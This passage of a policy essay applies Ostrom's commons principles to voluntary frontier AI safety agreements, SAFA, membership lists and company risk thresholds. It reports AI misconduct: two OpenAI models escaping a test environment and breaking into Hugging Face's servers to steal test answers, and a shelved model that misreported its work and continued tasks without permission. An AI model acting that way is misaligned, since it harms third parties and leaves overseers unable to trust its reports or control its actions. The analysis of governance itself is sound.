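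Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, seems to have had a large part in the agreement. An unnamed source cited in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) said that Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. According to reports summarised in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he proposed it at the dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the FMF, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

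A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for following up the agreement. It is chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, ending in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director will run a working group on the agreement. Another member, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, will build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force's leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but no new laws or rules were discussed at their first meeting.

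The September text had no dates, but the task force and the companies agreed on some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The deadline for hiring auditors is thus a month before the deadline for the standards. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

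News reports differ on whether these deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding", citing the news site Semafor. But the Semafor passage in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes "official deadlines" within a "nonbinding accord", and Stan also says that the pledges remain voluntary. The deadlines are more likely to be nonbinding, since LaCasse adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The December list of companies also names SpaceX where the September reports name xAI, which Musk also runs.

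### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two further sets of promises came from Europe within a month of each other. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting where the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was agreed on 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists ten companies that signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

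The companies promised outside testing and mechanisms for shutting models down. Macron described three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked effective enforcement.

The Dumfries House Principles are broader and less specific. They grew out of a meeting King Charles III held in September 2026 at Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions, drafted the ten principles and published them on 4 December. According to LaCasse, they call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control, and mention prudence, fairness and human dignity. The Straits Times' *King Charles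 and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that people should stay responsible for the most consequential decisions, and that the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

It is unclear whether anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, following the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Faisal (2026) writes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that people from those companies and Amazon agreed to the principles, but the document has no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. In both accounts, the companies helped write the principles and have publicly associated themselves with them.

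### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Unlike all these arrangements, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would turn promises into detailed standards for companies to meet. The idea began with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI instead of a new federal agency. 金融界's Chinese-language report *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) dates the proposal to 14 July 2026. The body would test the most powerful systems before their public release. Hassabis wrote that it would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to pay for first-rate technical staff and enough computing power to test models on a large scale.

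Hassabis based his idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Two days earlier, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere had accused the leading American companies of using safety as cover for a "cartel".

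These facts are on the record, but almost everything else known about SAFA comes from one article, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. It relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. Other outlets summarised the article, so their reports do not independently confirm it. According to the article, the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and its name was still tentative.

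Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally wanted the government involved. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, drawing on the same article, adds that the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

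The two explanations are compatible, since opposition from prominent executives could have cost the order its support. If 李's version is correct, two men who helped block a public-private regulator signed the White House agreement five days after news of its private replacement. Signatories to that agreement also meet regularly to set standards, and it is unclear how those meetings would relate to SAFA.

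SAFA's reported functions are as follows:

- supporting tests of models by third parties before deployment
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific standards of practice
- setting qualifications for the independent auditors who examine models and companies.

The third function could matter a good deal for promises like those made in Seoul, which let each company decide what counts as adequate. The fourth overlaps with the White House agreement, whose six signatories are due to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, so they will probably choose them before SAFA has decided who is qualified.

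The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself, although testing was central to Hassabis's proposal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some testing. According to 李, some members thought that CAISI might lack the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add to its existing tests. The group had not decided how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. Membership was also undecided, and critics worried about which developers the standards would cover and which would help to write them.

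The group was considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, were possible scientific advisers. Jinrongjie (金融界) reported that the companies had approached Krishnan about the top job, but Li cautioned that some of the candidates had not yet been formally contacted.

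The largest gap is in enforcement. Stan notes that nobody has set out what powers SAFA would have, so it is not known whether SAFA could fine or expel a company, publish a finding against it, or delay a model's release. FINRA's authority over brokers rests on federal law, but the September plan has no similar legal basis. SAFA had apparently not launched by early December 2026, which was still within the companies' timetable.

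### The arrangements compared

The monitors in this table are the people or bodies assigned a role in checking compliance. The last column covers only formal penalties, so it leaves out bad publicity and lost customers.

| Arrangement | Parties | Main obligations | Monitor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Seven companies at first, later sixteen | Test models, share risk information, protect weights, label AI content | None | None |
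| Frontier Model Forum (July 2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Meta from 2024 | Pay fees and support joint work; its guidance is optional | None for members' safety practices | None announced |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Sixteen companies at first, later twenty | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and withhold models whose risks stay too high | Each company judges its own models | None |
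| Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Set up internal controls, an internal checking team, an external audit and board oversight | Auditors and a board committee at each company; a White House task force follows progress | None announced |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Ten companies and six countries | Provide shutdown mechanisms, allow outside testing, share alerts about serious incidents | Outside testers of models | None reported |
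| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and others took part | Follow ten broad principles, including human control | None | None |
| SAFA (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; wider membership undecided | Meet standards for testing, incident reports and audits | Qualified auditors, and possibly SAFA itself | Not yet set out |

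## Who is bound and what is covered

Ostrom's first principle requires clear boundaries around both the people who may use a resource and the resource itself. If it is unclear who may use the resource, outsiders can take whatever the members leave, so members have less reason to hold back. Members can also all promise restraint and still disagree about what counts as overuse if the resource's own boundary is unclear. In the cases that Cox and colleagues coded, user boundaries separated successes from failures much better than resource boundaries did, so a gap in the user boundary is more worrying.

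In the five-firm game, a firm that shows restraint loses 3 and gains 1 for each firm that does so, itself included. Members of an agreement therefore come out ahead only if at least four firms join. More generally, if restraint loses a firm *c* and gains it *b* for each firm that shows restraint, an agreement needs more than *c*/*b* members. It can survive some outsiders as long as membership stays above that number.

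### Members and outsiders

The FMF sets three conditions for joining, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page:

- Capability: a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale.
- A record on safety: it must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a model, and that it supports outside evaluations and research.
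- Contribution: it must take part in the FMF's activities and help to fund its safety work for at least three years.

In summer 2026, the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that SpaceXAI, formerly Musk's xAI, was not a member, and neither was any start-up or smaller company.

The safety condition makes sense for a club, but it causes trouble for a commons because it excludes the developers whose restraint the others need most. A developer that denies the risks, or never lets a review delay a launch, cannot join. Unlike the villagers of Törbel, who could keep an outsider's cows off their pasture, the FMF can keep a company out of its meetings but cannot stop it from training models. If that company has a serious accident, the members lose public trust too.

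The Seoul commitments and the Joint Commitment of September 2026 cover some of the companies outside the FMF, but the Joint Commitment leaves out two FMF members. The last column shows an industry group that Nvidia launched in July 2026.

| Developer | FMF | Seoul commitments | Joint Commitment | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
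| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia, xAI (SpaceXAI) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere, Mistral | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhipu AI | No | Yes | No | No |
| Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab | No | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | No | No | No | No |

Only four companies appear on all of the first three lists. Duball reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said developers were "moving together as one" after the White House meeting in September, but two of the FMF's six members had not signed. Three of the best-known Chinese developers appear on none of the lists. The FMF's published conditions do not mention nationality, but it spends part of its time on threats from Chinese competitors, so it is unlikely to admit these three.

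### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The four companies on all three lists are also the only American developers in the table that have not joined the alliance. It started on 27 July 2026 and had more than 120 members about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Many members, such as Visa, BlackRock and Uber, use AI or defend against it but do not build frontier models.

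The alliance formed days after OpenAI disclosed an accident in which two of its models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, to steal the answers to the test. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues from this incident that defenders need open models and that governments should not impose blanket restrictions on them. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, closed AI tools blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download), on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. NVIDIA has an obvious commercial interest in open models, since it sells chips to people who run them, but the incident is a fair example of the problem. GLM comes from Zhipu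 AI, which belongs to neither group.

Both groups now want to collect reports of accidents. The alliance has proposed a confidential exchange for incidents and near misses, to warn affected organisations and identify safeguards that keep failing. The FMF's members have had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. It covers threats and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. Amazon and Microsoft are the only companies in both groups. In the July accident, the developer belonged to the FMF and the victim joined the alliance, so neither exchange would automatically have received accounts from both.

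Several bodies can govern one commons if each knows what it is responsible for. Nine irrigation associations in the Philippines do this under a joint board, but the groups through which frontier AI developers regulate themselves have no such board.

The requirement for a clear user boundary is therefore only half met. The FMF and the two sets of commitments have clear lists of who has promised what. But no list covers all the developers that can damage public trust or the margin of safety, and none of these groups can stop an outsider from doing so. This is an inference from the membership lists, since nobody appears to have published a test of them against Ostrom's first principle.

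### Which models count as frontier models

Nobody can set boundaries around public trust or the world's margin of safety, so the agreements instead cover AI models that could do enough damage to need special rules. The agreements call these frontier models but define the term differently.

In 2023, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) defined frontier models as only those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, in the wording that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Read literally, this excludes a model that merely equals the leader. The FMF later adopted a broader test for membership. According to its *Our mission* page, a general-purpose model must outperform every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous abilities. The FMF says it broadened the test on purpose, to include more companies that could contribute.

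Governments have tended to use the computing power spent on training to decide which models and developers their rules cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and places heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

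R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025, shows how much the choice of test matters. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of one) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the earlier model took about 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹², or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. The extra training that turned it into R1 added comparatively little. The table applies each test to R1 as released, regardless of when the rules took effect.

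| Definition | Test | Does R1 count? |
|---|---|---|
| FMF, 2023 | Exceeds the most advanced existing models | No; it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 |
| Seoul commitments | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Probably |
| FMF membership | Outperforms every model widely deployed for 12 months | Yes |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | No, unless regulators designate it individually |
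| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, then revenue for the heavier duties | No; the revenue test never applies |

R1 was trained with about a third of the computing power set by the European threshold and a thirtieth of that set by California's, yet it performed about as well as one of the best models then on sale. A developer can work out in advance whether it will cross a computing threshold, but such thresholds become less reliable as training gets more efficient. Capability tests track the actual danger more closely, but a developer learns the result only after building the model. Revenue is the easiest to check and mostly indicates who can afford to comply.

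Another weakness of the FMF's test is that the performance a model needs to count as frontier rises over time. Suppose a model released in 2026 can help a novice make a dangerous virus. By 2028, models that have been on sale for more than a year will probably outperform it, so it will no longer count as a frontier model, even though it can still help the novice. Better defences might have reduced the danger by then, but the definition does not take them into account. The thresholds in safety frameworks avoid this problem because they are based on what a model can do, not how it ranks, although each company writes its own.

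Third Way's policy memo *What Are Frontier AI Models* argues that finding the technically correct definition of a frontier model is not the most pressing question. That is reasonable for a legislator who can revise a law or give a regulator some discretion. But in a voluntary agreement, the definition is most of what the members have agreed to, and a company can leave a model out without breaking any promise.

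Even a good definition does not help people who cannot read it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August 2026 the White House reviewed its framework for vetting frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and had no plans to publish it. The irrigators Ostrom studied could enforce their rules on one another partly because every farmer knew the rules. A company outside the selected group cannot tell whether the White House framework would cover its next model.

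### Models inside the company and copies outside it

Some agreements apply mainly when a company releases a model, which leaves out whatever happens earlier. The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's accidents all happened during tests. The White House promises of 2023 focused on testing before release, but the Seoul commitments and the Joint Commitment also cover training, which improves the written boundary. In practice, though, an outsider may not know that an internal model exists, let alone whether it has crossed a threshold.

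Internal models also distort the FMF's definition, which compares a new model with widely deployed ones. If the leading companies keep their best models to themselves or share them only with selected partners, the standard stays low and more developers count as working at the frontier.

Distillation creates the opposite problem, because it lets outsiders copy the capabilities of the signatories' models. A developer distils a model by collecting its outputs and training another model on them. Just Security describes Chinese companies using deception to gain access to American models, distilling them, and releasing the results as open-weight models. The original model's safeguards do not reliably carry over, and anyone who downloads the distilled model can cheaply train away its refusals. According to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable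 model to develop Kimi K3.

The FMF's executive director, Chris Meserole, has testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12–18 months and that distillation helped cut that lead to 4–6 months. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap between open-weight and closed models in cyber abilities also shrank, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Just Security cites both estimates, but neither separates distillation from other causes such as better research, and Meserole represents companies that want help against distillation.

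A developer 12 to 18 months behind the leaders will usually fail to beat models that have been on sale for a year, while one 4 to 6 months behind will usually beat them. If Meserole's figures are roughly right, the leading Chinese developers have therefore moved inside the frontier as the FMF defines it, but they remain outside the FMF.

Comparing distillation to poaching is slightly misleading, because the original model is its developer's private property and works as well as before. Distillation instead uses up the benefit of the developer's restraint. When Anthropic gave an early version of its Mythos model only to trusted partners, it also made the model harder to distil. But Just Security points out that if several companies have comparable models, access to any one of them could be enough. This resembles the version of the game in which restraint is worthwhile only if all five firms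 show it. Even so, Meserole testified that the FMF's members had not discussed how to counter distillation because they feared antitrust law. A bill in Congress would relax that law for this purpose.

The resource boundary is weaker than the user boundary. This is partly unavoidable, and Stern saw no sense in drawing boundaries around a global resource. But developers could at least agree on which models their rules cover. At present, the same model can meet one definition but not another.

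### The dispute over SAFA's scope

The companies planning SAFA will have to choose a boundary, and people in the industry already disagree about where it should be. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would itself write the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluating. Critics worry that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and that competitors, especially open-model developers, would struggle to get a say in its standards.

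Standards can hurt small companies even when they apply to everyone. Suppose an audit costs $5 million. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 10 per cent for one earning $50 million. If customers or governments insist on audited models, the smaller company has to pay or leave the market.

Defenders of a wide boundary can answer that the rules have to cover anyone who could cause the harm. R1 came from a company with far less computing power than its American rivals, so an exemption for small developers could leave out a very capable model. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be fairer to newcomers than the critics suggest, because a start-up with a weak model would have no obligations. The reported plan also doesn't look like a simple plot against competitors, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would submit to evaluation first and leave Meta out of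 that round. But a company left out of the first round may also miss the drafting, and then have to meet the finished standards a year or two later.

Ostrom's cases complicate the objection, because their boundaries were barriers to entry. Törbel kept newcomers off its pasture so that the grass would last. If the world can tolerate only so much risk from AI, keeping out a sixth developer might also protect everyone. But Törbel's citizens had a recognised right to their pasture, while nobody has given three companies the right to decide who may take that limited risk. There is a strong case for a boundary based on capability, but those three companies have no special claim to draw it.

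One person who had worked with the FMF doubted that SAFA would solve much. According to 李's summary, this person told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another institution. SAFA would be more useful than another list of members if it published a single threshold and applied it to any developer that crossed it, including its founders.

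## Who makes the rules and who bears their costs

Frontier developers have not yet agreed on a common threshold for dangerous models, so each company decides in its own safety framework when its models count as dangerous and what it must do then. Ostrom's second principle is that such rules should fit local conditions and share costs in proportion to benefits, and her third is that the people they affect should be able to help change them. Sharing costs in proportion to benefits deserves particular attention because few other features separated successes from failures so clearly in the cases Cox and colleagues coded.

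### One threshold in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that recursive self-improvement, in which models help to build better models, could happen so fast that safety work falls behind.

The threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the point at which AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. That is harder to reach, since researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power.

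OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can use it to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

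Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, also has two levels. The lower level is reached when AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past. The higher level is reached when AI can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

| Company and level | Threshold | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the 2018–2024 rate of progress | Assess the risk in published reports; it may pause but need not |
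| OpenAI, High | An engineer's worth of help for every researcher | Tighten security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or five times the 2024 pace | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, lower | Progress substantially faster than in the past | Protect model weights better |
| Google DeepMind, higher | Full automation of a research team | Protect them better still |

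Suppose an improvement that took a company 20 weeks in 2024 now takes 7, because AI does much of the work. If we ignore the different base periods, Anthropic's threshold is 10 weeks and OpenAI's Critical threshold is 4. The company would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, unless it decided that it had a superhuman research scientist. Under Google DeepMind's framework, it would have to decide whether a threefold increase is "substantial".

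Even a precise threshold leaves room for judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its research threshold. But it admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Some of these differences show that the rules fit local conditions. OpenAI uses its own researchers as the benchmark for how much a model helps, and Google DeepMind uses its own teams, which is sensible because each company knows how its own staff work. Safeguards may also need to differ, since a company that releases a model's weights cannot withdraw the model later.

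But a threefold acceleration in AI research is about equally dangerous whichever company achieves it. In Valencia, neighbouring canals had different rules because each had its own water, while farmers along the same canal followed the same rules. AI developers all draw on one margin of safety, so developers who each write their own framework are like farmers on a single canal who each write their own rules. Common thresholds, with safeguards that vary by company, would fit better. This is an inference from Ostrom's principle, but OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared standards requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each successive threshold. They suggested detecting the thresholds partly with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI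 proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that they did not settle the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it.

Company frameworks have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Separate frameworks let companies try different rules and copy the ones that work, while a badly chosen shared threshold could fail at every company at once. That was a good reason for variety in 2023, when nobody had tried such rules, but it is a weaker reason for the present gap between a doubling and a fivefold increase.

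Developers also have to update their rules as their models advance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI found that its forthcoming Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity and said it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra, but it was still revising its rules when this first Critical-level model arrived.

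### The cost of holding back alone

In the five-firm game, a firm bears the full burden of its own restraint but receives only part of the benefit. Two decisions in autumn 2026 roughly illustrate this in practice.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from teams that advance its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called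 six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Suppose a company is 12 weeks ahead of its nearest rival. It loses half its lead if it waits six weeks alone, but keeps all of it if every company waits six weeks. The original game leaves this out, because a firm that shows restraint loses 3 units however many others join. Among close competitors, much of what a company loses by waiting is its position, so each could lose far less by agreeing to wait together than by waiting alone.

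The benefit to everyone else may have been small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that, according to the group's model, delaying Anthropic's training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic would delay its run by 14 to 21 days for each day the world gained. One reason the gain is so small is that the company's other research continues during the delay.

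Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. He proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effects of such waits with the same group's model, so their figures are not independent of Lifland's.

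| Measure | Estimate | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Lifland | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait after each new model | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |
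| 60–90-day wait after each new model | Lifland | About 2 months to fully automated AI research |

Waiting after every model slows development more than a single late start does, because the delay recurs in each round of improvement. It still slows development less than its length suggests, since researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

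These estimates measure only time, so they leave out the pretraining delay's other purpose, which was to make the weights harder to steal. If six weeks of work makes them much harder to steal, the world is safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day. It is also unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Investors do not seem to have minded. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, says that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

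OpenAI made the other decision in September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as the company confirmed (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was due in October and was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, it was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had or had not done. It was also more prone to continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

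The cancellation was probably expensive, but it is limited evidence that a company will make sacrifices for other people. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. In the game's terms, OpenAI received some of the benefit of its own restraint. A harder test would be a model that is pleasant and reliable for ordinary customers but could help a terrorist make a virus, because most of the benefit of withholding it would go to strangers.

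OpenAI had already accepted other costs that summer. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after its models broke into Hugging Face. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 per cent. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman says the move towards safety has a cost but is worth it to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly. His argument concerns a shared reputation, so if OpenAI's spending preserves trust in the whole industry, its rivals benefit without contributing.

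Amodei argues that restraint also benefits the company that exercises it, in what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible while skilled researchers are scarce, though the evidence is his own account and he has an interest in the conclusion. It also works best for practices that are visible and require little sacrifice. A recruit can easily ask a rival to publish its test results, but the rival would give up much more by agreeing to pause when refusing could put it in the lead.

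On balance, the developers do not meet the requirement of proportion. No agreement among them divides restraint the way Törbel divided maintenance work, for example by having companies with more computing power wait longer. The most cautious company therefore gives up the most. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone, and asks the American government to support international work on tools for slowing down together.

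### Who counts as affected

AI companies can change their own rules more easily than almost any village could. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in the last three months. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence a developer should assemble before continuing a frontier training run. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify them.

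If "those affected" are the companies that must obey the rules, their individual frameworks seem to meet Ostrom's third principle very well. Shared rules meet it less well, since Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the Joint Commitment and three companies are designing SAFA.

The objection is that the people most exposed to harm have no vote. Ostrom's villagers both used the pasture and depended on it, so a herder who voted for a higher grazing limit would see his own cows go hungry. When an AI developer raises its threshold, it gets the sales, while most of the people whom an accident could kill have never heard of the threshold. Ostrom could write of people affected by the rules without separating those who benefit from those who are harmed, because in her cases they were largely the same people. Stern's broader version of the principle suits frontier AI better because there the two groups are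 largely different.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. His summary of the argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. On this view, sincere concern doesn't make a company a suitable representative of the public, because its interests differ from the public's.

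One reply is that other people can speak for the public. Elected governments have the best claim to do so, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges them to act. But so far the American government has mostly left writing the rules to companies, and it cannot represent people in other countries who face the same risks. Outside experts bring knowledge but are less independent if the company chooses them.

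Trustees could reduce that problem. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to keep the company to its public mission. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised them to request outside reviews of its risk reports, required their approval for its choice of reviewers and promised them regular briefings. This is an improvement, because Anthropic can no longer pick a friendly reviewer without the trustees' approval. However, the change concerns who checks Anthropic's reasoning and leaves the thresholds as they were, and the public can neither elect nor remove the trustees.

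Most people's limited knowledge of AI is a good reason to leave the design of tests for dangerous abilities to specialists, but a much weaker reason to exclude the public from deciding how much danger is acceptable. OpenAI's framework, for instance, counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Expertise in machine learning can't show that this is the right threshold. Citizens or their representatives could set the acceptable level of risk and leave specialists to judge whether a model exceeds it. None of the three companies' frameworks works this way, so the third principle is met for companies but largely unmet for the public.

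### Adapting a rule and abandoning it

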